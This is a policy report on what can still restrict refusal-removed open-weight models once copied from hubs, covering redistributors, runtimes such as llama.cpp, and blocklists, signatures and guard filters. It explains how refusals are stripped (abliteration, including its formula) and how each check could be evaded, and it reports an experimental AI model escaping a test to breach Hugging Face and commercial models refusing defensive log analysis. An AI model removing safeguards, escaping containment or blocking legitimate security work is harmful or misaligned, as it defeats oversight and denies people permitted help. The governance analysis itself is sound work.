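# What can still restrict modified open-weight AI models once copies have left the model hubs

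## How a modified model reaches a private computer, and who stands along the way

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and a few small files describing the model's structure and vocabulary can run the model without the developer's involvement. Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and users reach them over the internet.

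Developers usually train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with explosives or fraud. Someone who has the weights can alter them to remove these refusals. A "modified model" is a copy altered in this way or for a purpose that the main model-sharing sites forbid. For example, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Open models are also getting stronger. A British government institute put the best ones only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

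Whether anyone can still restrict a modified model's copies after they leave the hubs depends on how they reach the user and which companies and programs the user needs along the way.

### From release to offline use

The developer of a chat model with 7 billion parameters, for example, might upload its weights to a model hub, a website where people publish and download models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes Hugging Face as the main hub worldwide, with more than 2 million models. Civitai is another hub, best known for image models.

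Next, someone downloads the model and removes the refusals. This has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing. Newer models are still vulnerable. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could strip the protections from all 21 leading open-weight models they tested. The work also takes less skill than it did, because automated tools now do in minutes what once took an expert, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Whoever made the altered copy can then upload it to the hub as a new model.

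At this point the file is still too big for many home computers. A redistributor, someone who repackages another person's model in formats that ordinary computers can run, shrinks it by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

Size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Real files are a little larger, because 4-bit formats store some extra scaling numbers and often keep the more sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. According to the instructions for llama.cpp's *quantize*, a widely used conversion tool, the 4-bit setting in their examples averages about 4.9 bits per weight and shrinks the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 4.9 GB. The program loads the whole file, so according to the same instructions the model needs as much memory as disk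 space. A long conversation needs some more, but the model still fits on an ordinary laptop. The 4-bit version is somewhat less accurate than the 16-bit one, but in the project's own measurements it generated text more than twice as fast.

Large models need a workstation or server. At the same setting, the 70-billion-parameter Llama takes 43 GB and the 405-billion-parameter one takes 249 GB. Someone who wants the most capable modified model may therefore have to rent a machine from a cloud company, which has its customers' names and payment details. Only the smaller models run offline on a laptop, though they can handle a growing share of what people want from a model.

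Many people get their copy of a model from a little-known redistributor rather than its developer. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, a single repackaging account, lmstudio-community, drew 16.4% of Hugging Face downloads, compared with 9.6% for the developer DeepSeek. Those figures cover all models, modified or not, and downloads are only a rough proxy for use. Users don't strictly need a redistributor, because llama.cpp provides a free conversion tool, and a page on Hugging Face runs it for people who would rather not install anything.

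To run the file, the user needs an inference runtime, the program that loads the weights and computes the model's output. One leading runtime is llama.cpp. According to its installation notes, it is available through several package managers, as a ready-made program or as source code. It can load a file already on the disk or one from Hugging Face. Because the source code is open, anyone may also maintain a fork, a copy developed separately from the original.

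Few beginners deal with a runtime directly. They install a front end, such as LM Studio, which provides a chat window and has a runtime underneath, or they use a model registry, a catalogue from which software fetches models by name. Ollama combines a registry and a runtime, so a user can download a model and start a conversation by typing a short command and the model's name.

### Why the developer cannot call the copy back

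After the download, no step in this chain needs a remote server. The weights are data, and the runtime uses them to process the user's words on the user's own processor. LM Studio's *Offline Operation* lists chatting with a model, asking questions about documents, and serving the model to other machines on a local network as functions that work without an internet connection. Users need a connection to search for models, download them, fetch new runtimes and check for updates. Even the model download is optional, since a user can "sideload" a file from another source, such as a friend's USB stick.

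The model's developer therefore learns nothing about how people use it, and the makers of the software learn very little. Under Ollama's *Privacy Policy*, the company has no access to prompts or answers that a user processes locally, though it may collect limited data such as the app's version and a count of requests.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between closed and open-weight models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because taking down the download page would leave every existing copy working. A developer can also publish a guard model, a separate classifier that screens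 the main model's inputs or outputs, but whoever runs the main model decides whether to switch the guard on.

Software updates are the one way a company may still reach a private computer that runs a modified model. Ollama downloads updates automatically on Mac and Windows and applies them at a restart. A maintainer could in principle ship a version that blocks certain files from loading. The block would affect only users who install that version, and a computer that stays offline would never receive it.

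### The control points on the path

A control point is an actor or component that can stop, slow or set conditions on the spread or use of a model. Several are on the path just described. Search engines and payment companies are outside it because they never handle the file, but they affect whether people find the file and whether the sites that offer it can pay their bills.

| Control point | What it could do | Hold over a copy already on a disk |
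|---|---|---|
| Model hubs and other hosts | Delete a model, or demand identification before download | None |
| Model registries | Drop a model from the catalogue | None |
| Search engines | Demote or remove links to models, tools and guides | None |
| Payment companies | Stop serving a site that shares forbidden models | None |
| App stores | Reject or remove an app that runs or relies on such models | Little, once the app is installed |
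| Runtime and front-end maintainers | Refuse to load particular models in new versions | Only if the user updates |
| Makers of guard models | Supply a filter for requests and answers | Only if the user keeps it on |
| Hardware makers | Build chips or drivers that check what they run | Possible in principle, on devices with such a check |

Hardware attracts attention because, as the right-hand column shows, a user who has downloaded a model still needs a program and a processor to run it, and the program is far easier to replace. But users don't all depend on a single chip company. The llama.cpp code runs on Apple, Intel-type and RISC-V processors and on graphics chips from Nvidia, AMD and the Chinese firm Moore Threads.

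*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats software measures as layers that are not enough alone but are valuable for what they add to one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise accepts that prevention is not enough once weights are public, and calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation.

### Lawful reasons to run such models

Any of these restrictions can also affect people who are doing nothing wrong. The best-documented recent case is from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The company's security team wanted to use language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading models on commercial services. The requests were full of real attack commands, and the services'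 safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and says they refused a large part of the work.

The team switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. The team said that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the logs left the company. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* traces the break-in to an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test.

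The case is good evidence that refusals can stop urgent defensive work, and that having a model under one's own control is useful when that happens. It is weaker evidence for the value of modified models in particular, since Hugging Face does not describe its copy of GLM-5.2 as altered and the ordinary version may have been enough. The company also runs the largest hub and has an interest in open weights, although it says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

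Other reasons are more routine. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, says organisations choose open-weight models for lower costs, data privacy and greater control. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works, and Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. People quoted by WYSU suggest using models without refusals for cybersecurity research, catching criminals and simulating terrorist attacks for the police. Some users also want to remove restrictions that have little to do with safety, such as the censorship in Chinese models. OpenMined cites an analysis that found users can often do this fairly easily.

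Nobody knows the ratio of lawful to harmful use because the models run privately, and the only evidence is anecdotal. WYSU mentions accounts on X that made pornography, a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives, and a cybercrime forum where one user recommended a refusal-removal tool to another who was planning scam calls.

### Four questions for every lever

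Since the levers differ so much, it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. What share of users does it reach? A lever may be technically ready and still miss the people in question. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways of governing AI while it runs and finds that fifteen already have the underlying technology in commercial use. But the ratings describe large commercial providers, and Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in their coverage.
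2. What does avoiding it cost a novice and an expert? Someone who finds models only through the search box in LM Studio loses them if the search stops showing them. Someone who can compile a runtime loses a few minutes. One average figure for both would mislead, particularly if the expert can package the workaround and hand it to the novice.
3. What lawful use does it hit? A rule against one model built for abuse images touches few legitimate users. A runtime that rejected every model without refusals would also lock out security researchers, and one that accepted only approved files would stop anybody who trains a model at home.
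4. Who has the authority and the motive to pull it? A volunteer who maintains a runtime can change the code this afternoon and may see no reason to. A government may have every reason and no jurisdiction over the site.

The answers determine which of three effects a restriction has. Removal means that people who would have used the model no longer can, or no longer do. Friction means that they still can, but need more time, money or skill. Displacement means that the activity continues at another site, with another tool or through another payment method. A single restriction can have all three effects at once, on different people.

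Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people use or want a modified model and the hub deletes it. Three hundred already have the file and are unaffected. Another 450 find it on a different site, 100 make their own version from the original model, which is still on the hub, and 150 give up. The hub's figures show a fall of 100%, but use falls by only 15%. The deletion also made the model harder to get for many of the 550 who found another way. Adding difficulty can matter a good deal if the people who give up are impulsive or unskilled and would have done harm, but it matters much less if most of them were just curious.

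A count of deleted pages is therefore weak evidence about use by itself, and evidence from the places people might have moved to is worth more. The developer of one refusal-removal tool told WYSU's reporter that he is already working to keep it available in case hubs take down the models it produces. Ansari cites a stronger claim by another scholar, Gomes, that restricting access to open-weight models without matching controls on hardware simply displaces the risk. That is too strong as a general rule, because some people may give up, and how many do will depend on the restriction and on how easily they can find another copy.

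## Where copies of modified models are concentrated

How easily people can find another copy depends on how many copies exist and who publishes them. The most detailed count so far is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security company 10a Labs, which searched Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub for material published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest a model without refusals, including Chinese and Japanese ones. They also checked everything published by 15 accounts already known to be prolific. This gave them 17,727 candidate repositories, which are pages that hold a model's files; one model can have many. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected about 30% as false hits, leaving 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges of modified models with other models,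 and 178 datasets. In a similar search of GitHub, the researchers found 1,643 applications that use a modified model, recommend one, or have one as the default.

### Many producers, few redistributors

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published models with refusals removed, and 61% of them had published only one, so a hub that deleted the busiest accounts would still face hundreds of others. Heretic, a tool released in late 2025, reduced removing refusals to a single command. The number of new original modified models rose from about 89 a month before its release to about 338 a month after.

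Repackaging is much more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts do it, but three of them published 4,205 of the 8,164 copies, or 52%. The largest, mradermacher, partly automates its conversions and takes requests from the public through a system with about 3,000 discussions. Only 24% of producers also repackage, so most rely on others to convert their models into files that fit on a laptop.

Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement. The count could also exaggerate the concentration, because it covered the full output of known prolific accounts but included other accounts only if a keyword matched. The names at the top are still reliable. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used a separate keyword list and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by September 2025, with the same three accounts at the top in the same order.

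The number of copies is a poor guide to downloads, though, as a comparison of the two studies shows.

| Account | Repackaged copies (10a Labs) | Share of all copies | Rank by downloads (Sokhansanj) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | 1st |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% | 25th |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% | 13th |
| mlx-community | 218 | 3% | 21st |
| tensorblock | 127 | 2% | 22nd |

In Sokhansanj's data, the five most downloaded accounts had 60.6% of downloads and the top 20 had 85.8%. (The abstract gives the first figure for the "top 5%" of providers, but the results show that it is for five accounts.) Mradermacher had 21.5%. The accounts below 20th place shared the remaining 14.2%, so the one in 25th had at most about 3%. By the same reasoning, so did the one in 13th. Mradermacher and these two accounts, which are behind 52% of the copies, therefore had about 22% to 27% of the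 downloads of modified models, originals included. These are all-time totals, which favour old accounts. TheBloke, in second place, has been much less active recently.

Sokhansanj also reports that quantised versions make up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. The download figure, which would mean that redistributors matter far less than 10a Labs thinks, is probably the result of a labelling error. Sokhansanj counts a repository as full-precision whenever its name and tags give no sign of quantisation. But a chart in the study attributes 24.5 million of the same 29.6 million downloads to GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, and most people who choose GGUF want a quantised model. The study's text gives 2.76 million for GGUF and doesn't explain the difference.

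Ordinary open models also depend on a few repackagers. Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs, counting at most one download per user per day, and found that three repackaging accounts had over 22% of recent downloads across all kinds of open models. One of the three is mlx-community, which converts models for Apple computers and ranks fourth in the table above. If Hugging Face closed that account because of its 218 modified copies, it would also cut off many people who had never used a modified model.

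The amount of lawful material on the other accounts is uncertain. 10a Labs estimates that modified models make up 80% of mradermacher's output and 6% of RichardErkhov's. But RichardErkhov's account has more than 26,000 models, so its 364 modified copies are about 1.4% of the total, and the other estimates may also be inaccurate.

### If the three largest accounts disappeared

If Hugging Face closed all three accounts, the other accounts would hold 3,959 copies (8,164 − 4,205), an average of 1.1 for each of the 3,471 originals, down from 2.4.

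The average doesn't show how many models would lose every copy, but a rough estimate is possible. If each model's copies are spread over the accounts at random, each copy has a 51.5% chance of belonging to one of the three. A model with three copies would lose all of them with probability 0.515³ = 0.137, so it would keep at least one about 86% of the time. A model with two copies would keep at least one 73% of the time, and a model with a single copy would keep it 48% of the time. The original stays up in every case, because the calculation removes only repackagers.

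The 86% estimate for a model with three copies assumes that the copies are spread randomly across accounts, but one account can hold several. Triangle104's *Llama* collection, for example, lists one Llama model without refusals as separate repositories at 4, 5 and 6 bits, and each would count as a copy. If all three copies come from one account, the chance that any survive is 48%, the same as for a single copy. The real figure is presumably somewhere between the two.

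Popular models have far more than three copies. Other accounts have made about 1,800 copies of the producer huihui-ai's 192 originals, an average of more than nine per original. Other producers' originals average 1.9 copies. Closing the three accounts would therefore mainly threaten the copies of obscure models.

The starting figure of 2.4 copies is at least roughly right. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a different method to identify 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. Of these, 8,647 were compressed versions, or about 2.9 for every uncompressed one.

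The arithmetic also assumes that nobody reacts. In practice, a few people could repackage the originals again, since tensorblock, the fifth-largest account, is an automated service run by three people. But mradermacher has been adding more than 100 modified copies a month, and if nobody took over that work, people who can't convert a file themselves would have fewer new models to choose from. Most of the effect would be inconvenience for beginners, and it would last only until another account filled the gap.

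### The account that did disappear

One of the three accounts, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models some time after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them or why. It says that the account's 936 copies persist elsewhere, but it doesn't report searching for them after the removal.

The claim is plausible because most of the originals belonged to other people and several redistributors often convert the same model. Someone could test it by looking up the models behind the 936 copies, counting how many still have a ready-made version, and comparing their downloads before and after. Without such a check, the case shows that a hub can lose a large redistributor, but not whether use fell.

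Any fall was probably small, given the account's low share of downloads. But the account carried some potent models. When Sokhansanj put unsafe requests to 25 models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen from this account complied with 96% of the requests, tying for the highest score. Users also lost harmless models. Triangle104's *Code* collection offered ordinary versions of Qwen's coding models, one of which showed 1,400 downloads, compared with 157 for a 5-bit copy of the modified Llama.

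### Registries and default models

10a Labs looked at GitHub applications built on modified models and checked their READMEs, the introductory files that tell people how to install a project. It found that 43% mention Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications built on modified models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth accelerated in mid-2025, as Ollama's registry was becoming a mature way to install models. Heretic's surge in new models can't have caused the acceleration, because the surge began months later.

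The Dolphin family of modified models powers 499 of the applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's catalogue, from which users can install it with a single command. Huihui-ai's models have 1,800 copies on Hugging Face but power only 109 of the applications, although these include some of the most popular.

If ease of installation drives use, a registry may be better placed than a hub to restrict a modified model. If Ollama dropped Dolphin from its catalogue, the installation command in hundreds of projects would immediately stop working for new users. Experienced users would point the application at a file from Hugging Face instead, but beginners following the instructions line by line might well give up. The effect would fade as the projects' authors updated their instructions, some within days. A registry could also stop featuring the model without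 removing it, or an application's author could make an ordinary model the default. Either step would change what people get when they don't choose a model, but those who want the modified one could still get it.

The percentages are weaker evidence that Ollama caused the growth than they appear, because 10a Labs did not compare these applications with ordinary AI applications on GitHub. If ordinary applications also multiplied in 2025 and mention Ollama 43% of the time, the figures reflect Ollama's general popularity. A README may also tell people to install Ollama and then load a file from somewhere else, in which case restrictions on Ollama's catalogue would not affect them.

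A registry would have no control over some users. In 110 of the projects, the code connects a model to the messaging app Telegram, so people can chat with it without installing anything. Only the person who sets up the bot needs a copy. Users of commercial websites don't need a copy either. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored open models, and 18 of these applications offered the same model, MythoMax. Because these sites run on servers and many charge their users, hosting and payment companies have more influence over them than a registry does.

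If a registry removed modified models, most of the projects that lost one would have no openly malicious purpose. Many are general chatbots or tools for processing documents. How much lawful use the removal would disrupt depends on how one classifies the applications. 10a Labs classified 411 of its 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous and had no category for harmless applications. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review GitHub projects by hand. Of the 229 projects that used an uncensored model, the reviewers judged 14 (6%) to be malicious, all for explicit or offensive role-play and stories, and considered most of the others benign.

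Some modified models are commercial. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of Dolphin from Dolphin's creator. A company with paying customers is easier to pressure than an anonymous hobbyist, but redistributors have already made 73 copies of that model.

### What the counts leave out

All these studies rely heavily on people's labels for their models, which are only roughly accurate. In Sokhansanj's tests, 20 modified models complied with an average of 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8% for 5 ordinary models. The later journal version, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), revises these averages to 80.0% and 19.2%. But in the earlier results, one supposedly uncensored model based on Llama complied with 35%, less than an unaltered DeepSeek model at 41%. Counts of repositories therefore include some failed attempts to uncensor models.

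Download figures for uncensored models can also include models that nobody modified. Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, so their list includes the unmodified Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has the most downloads, at about 20 million. Their figures therefore don't measure demand for models modified to remove refusals.

The same study tested automatic classifiers on a set of models that the researchers had already labelled. Keyword matching was right 74% of the time, and Llama 3.3, using each model's description, was right 85% of the time. The researchers' own method, which also traces which models and datasets each model derives from, was right 99% of the time. GPT-5 is stronger than Llama 3.3, but even at half Llama's error rate it would have misclassified more than a thousand of 10a Labs' 17,727 candidates.

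Any total also goes out of date quickly. In September 2025 Sokhansanj saw signs that growth was slowing, but two months later Heretic reversed the trend. Heretic automates abliteration, a technique that finds the pattern in a model's internal activity that leads to a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. By May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

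A bigger gap is that 10a Labs looked for models only on Hugging Face, so its count misses Chinese hubs and private collections. Lin and colleagues searched five other hubs for the models they had identified and found 3,826 of them, or 33%, on at least one. Two Chinese hubs, OpenCSG and ModelScope, had 2,473 and 1,670 respectively. The journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* plays down such sites, on the grounds that far fewer people use them and that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope. That may be right about current use, but people can still turn to a little-used site when their usual source closes. The survival estimates above are too low for anyone willing to look there. Lin and colleagues reported their findings to the hubs, and OpenCSG and WiseModel promised improvements, but nobody has published a later count that would show whether the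 copies were removed.

No study observed what happens on private computers, and download counts can overstate or understate the number of copies. A rented server that downloads a model again every morning adds 365 downloads a year, while a file that one person downloads and copies for 50 colleagues adds one. Redistributors often do not require the login that the original developer does, so there may be no record of who downloaded their copies.

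## What the maintainers of inference software could block

People need an inference runtime to run a modified model, wherever they got it, and many front ends share the same one. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) traces both Ollama and LM Studio to llama.cpp, whose own README lists 35 applications that depend on it. If llama.cpp's maintainers added a restriction to the code and the makers of those applications passed it on, it could reach people who have never heard of llama.cpp.

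The restriction would mainly affect language models. The image models that people modify to make synthetic abuse material mostly run on other software, so llama.cpp's maintainers can do little to restrict them.

### Who decides what goes into llama.cpp

Anyone can propose a change to llama.cpp, but only a maintainer can merge it into the official version. The first maintainer was Georgi Gerganov, who released the program in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA model on a MacBook. The original README described the program as "hacked in an evening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). In June 2023, Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, to support the work, with backing from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

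In February 2026 ggml.ai joined Hugging Face, and Gerganov and the core team became full-time employees there. Some people with a say in the project work elsewhere, such as an IBM engineer whom Lee and colleagues mention as a member of its GitHub organisation. The code kept its MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it as long as they keep the copyright notice. A new owner could put later versions under a stricter licence, but the versions already published would remain free to use.

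Hugging Face may soon have an owner too. Lee and colleagues cite a report that it had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia to avoid having one dominant investor. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy the whole company for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The deal has not closed. As of December 4, Nvidia still needed clearance from regulators and was still aiming to close in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*). The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

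Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks Nvidia's promises about openness, lists three from the company's securities filing: the platform will stay open, people will still be able to upload and download the models they choose, and Hugging Face will continue to support other chipmakers. The page treats a fourth, that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use Hugging Face, as Huang's personal promise, although it is also in his post on the company's blog.

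None of the four promises mentions llama.cpp or models without refusals. Taken literally, the promise about uploading and downloading would prevent the hub from banning modified models. But the company could change its policy after the deal closes, and governments may limit its choice. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of the filing, notes a new warning to investors that governments could restrict open-source models.

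If the sale goes through, a single company will make the most widely used AI chips, own the main hub and employ the core team of a leading runtime. A government that wanted a block in the runtime could approach that company, but the licence would still let everybody else remove the block.

### What the project's records show

Lee and colleagues collected 7,681 changes that maintainers merged between March 2023 and March 2026. They sorted the changes by the part of the code affected and worked out each contributor's employer from email addresses, GitHub profiles and project membership. They also read company announcements, blogs and project discussions to learn why people contributed.

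By the end of that period, llama.cpp supported 17 hardware backends, each containing the code for one kind of processor or graphics system. It also supported 104 model families, which are groups of related models that need their own code. The companies behind the models did very little of this work. Across the 69 families with at least five merged changes, the median number of changes by a model's owner was zero. Owners made 6.7% of the changes overall, while the core team made 34.4% and people with no known employer made 30.2%.

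The owners' share is probably a slight underestimate, because an Alibaba engineer with a blank GitHub profile would count as having no known employer. But even if a third of those with no known employer worked for the models' owners, the owners' share would be about 17%, or half the core team's share.

These figures suggest that a model's developer has little influence over whether llama.cpp runs altered copies of the model. The developer usually doesn't maintain the relevant code, so it can't threaten to stop maintaining it. The core team has much more influence, but a record of who wrote the code can't show whether the maintainers would ever use that influence to block a model, or whether users would accept the block.

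llama.cpp will load any compatible file already on the disk, so people who have a copy of a model can run it without going through Hugging Face. Lee and colleagues argue that Hugging Face is becoming an "obligatory passage point" for local AI, a sociological term for a place everyone has to go through. They have good evidence that the site shapes what people find and which options they see first, but "obligatory" is too strong for running a model.

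### Blocking files by fingerprint

The simplest restriction would be a blocklist of model hashes. A hash is a short number computed from all the bytes in a file. Identical files have the same hash, but changing one byte produces a completely different one. The runtime could compute a model's hash before loading it and refuse any model whose hash is on the list.

A blocklist of file fingerprints would catch files that people pass around unchanged, but a single modified model exists as many different files. llama.cpp can quantise a model to seven sizes between 1.5 and 8 bits per weight, and some sizes come in several variants. Two redistributors who choose the same size can still produce different files if their settings or descriptions differ. Models from huihui-ai, the popular producer in the 10a Labs count, have more than nine repackaged copies each on average. If a typical copy contains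 six files, blocking one of these models would take over 50 fingerprints. At that rate, blocking all 8,164 repackaged copies in the count would take about 49,000, and the roughly 338 new models a month would add almost 5,000 monthly.

The whole list would take up less than 2 MB at 32 bytes per hash, but a user could easily give a listed file a new hash. Hugging Face provides a web page for editing the descriptive data in a GGUF file, and changing the description there changes the file's hash without altering any weights. The maintainers could hash only the weights, but then anyone could get past the check by quantising the original again at a different setting.

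They could also look for files that are similar to a known modified model. This is harder than it sounds, because removing refusals can change the weights less than quantisation does. In its simplest form, abliteration takes a table of weights W and a direction r that is linked to refusing, and subtracts the part of W that lies along r:

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

Here r is a list of numbers scaled to length 1, with 4,096 entries in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. If an average share of W lies along r, the edit removes 1/4,096 of W's squared size. The difference between W′ and W is then √(1/4,096) = 1/64 of W's size, or about 1.6%. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changes them by roughly 8%. A similarity test loose enough to match a modified model in all its quantised versions would therefore also match the ordinary model, which still refuses requests.

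A more specialised test could check how much still lies along r. By the same rough arithmetic, a 4-bit abliterated model would have less than 1% of the normal squared amount there (0.08² = 0.0064), which would be easy to detect. The test would work only if the maintainers knew r for each original model and the maker of the modified copy had removed nearly the same direction. It would miss models retrained to comply, and abliterated models whose makers had put a small random amount back along r.

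Even a perfect test for modified models would work only in copies of the inference software that include it. Someone with the source code can delete the test and recompile the software.

### Loading only signed models

With a signature check, the maintainers would keep a list of trusted publishers, and the runtime would load a file only if one of them had signed it with a private cryptographic key. Quantising the model again or editing its description wouldn't get around the check, because any change to a signed file invalidates the signature.

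The check would also stop a lot of ordinary use. A developer's signature on its original weights doesn't cover the smaller file that a redistributor makes from them, so redistributors would need keys too. The maintainers would have to decide whether to trust mradermacher, which repackages ordinary models as well as modified ones. Anyone who trains a model at home would need a key, or a setting that turns off the check.

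If the maintainers gave a signing key to anyone who asked, signatures would show which account published a modified model but wouldn't prevent anyone from running it. The signatures could help investigators trace models if getting a key required proof of identity.

Checks of this kind work well when users want them. llama.cpp's README gives developers of Apple apps the expected hash of a prebuilt version of the library, so their tools can reject a corrupted or altered download. Those developers benefit from the check, so they have no reason to remove it. Someone who deliberately downloads a model that doesn't refuse requests gets no such benefit, and can delete the signature check or add another key to the trusted list.

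### Filters, model families and download settings

The maintainers could instead ship a guard model and turn it on by default. A guard checks requests and answers, so the number of different files the main model exists in doesn't matter. How much harmful material it would catch depends on its accuracy. At llama.cpp's usual 4-bit setting, a guard with 1 billion parameters takes up about 0.6 GB of memory, while one with 8 billion would double the memory needed to run a chat model of the same size.

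A filter in llama.cpp's chat window would miss requests that other programs send to its server. A filter in the server would catch them, but it might also block defensive work like Hugging Face's after its break-in. People with lawful reasons to turn the filter off would want a switch, and if the maintainers provided one, everyone else could use it too. Without a switch, somebody would have to edit the code to remove the filter. Having the filter on by default would mostly affect people who never change their settings, including some who don't know that their application uses a modified model.

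Refusing to support a model family would be a much blunter measure. The runtime needs code that describes how the parts of each family's models fit together. But removing a model's refusals doesn't change that structure, and according to the README, fine-tuned versions of supported models typically work too. The maintainers therefore couldn't block modified copies of Qwen this way without also blocking Qwen itself. The measure makes sense only for a new family built for a forbidden purpose, but the modified models in circulation are mostly versions of ordinary ones.

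The last option is to change where llama.cpp gets its models. A user can type a short command with an account and a model name, and the program fetches the file from Hugging Face. The maintainers could make the command use a smaller catalogue of approved models instead. This would mostly stop beginners, as when a registry drops a model. More experienced users could set the MODEL_ENDPOINT option to the address of any site that works like Hugging Face, or download the file in a browser.

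The current default already gives Hugging Face some of this power. If the hub deletes a model, the command for that model fails for everyone who hasn't already downloaded it, without any change to llama.cpp. This probably stops beginners more effectively than a check in the runtime would, because there is no code for anyone to remove.

### What it costs to leave the official version

Users who object to a restriction can avoid it most easily by staying on an older version, which will keep running every model it already supports. Someone could also maintain a fork that copies each official update and removes the check. Only one competent person needs to do this, because everyone else can download the result. A fork developed without the official updates would take much more work.

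The figures from Lee and colleagues give a rough idea of the difference.

| Task | Merged changes in llama.cpp |
|---|---|
| Removing one check | Perhaps one, with repairs when nearby code changes |
| Supporting one model family | Median of 5, maximum of 32 |
| Supporting one hardware backend | Median of 40, maximum of 792 |
| Everything the project did in three years | 7,681, or about seven a day |

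A change can be anything from a few lines to a major rewrite, so these counts don't measure hours of work. Because of coding agents, the work would probably also take less effort now than the historical figures suggest. A fork that supported only Nvidia and Apple hardware would still suit many home users, although those two backends have needed the most changes, about 800 for Nvidia and 420 for Apple.

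Some of that work could continue without a company behind it. Nvidia's engineers write only a small part of the code for Nvidia chips. The largest individual contributor is a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, who contributes in a personal capacity. AMD and Moore Threads mostly add thin layers that translate the Nvidia code for their own chips, so a fork that kept the Nvidia code working could support much of what those chips need with little extra work.

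KoboldCpp shows that a small project can maintain a fork for years. It began as a fork of llama.cpp in 2023, and its maintainers regularly bring in improvements from the official version. They chose a different licence, the AGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share the source code.

In August 2023, new versions of llama.cpp stopped loading a large number of existing models because the project had adopted the GGUF format and dropped support for the previous one. KoboldCpp, a fork of llama.cpp, continued to load both formats, and people who kept an old copy of llama.cpp could also keep using their old models. However, the maintainers weren't trying to keep anyone away from a model, and redistributors soon converted the popular ones. The episode is good evidence that a fork can preserve what the official version drops, but weak evidence of how many people would change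 programs to escape a ban.

### When slow support matters more than a block

A fork that copies official updates gets support for new models and hardware with little work, so it can last as long as the official code stays public. If Hugging Face or a later owner stopped publishing new versions, the fork's maintainers would have much more work to do. In the six months to March 2026, llama.cpp added support for 16 new models from Chinese companies, about one every 11 days. The fork's maintainers would have to add all such support themselves, or their users would gradually be left with older models.

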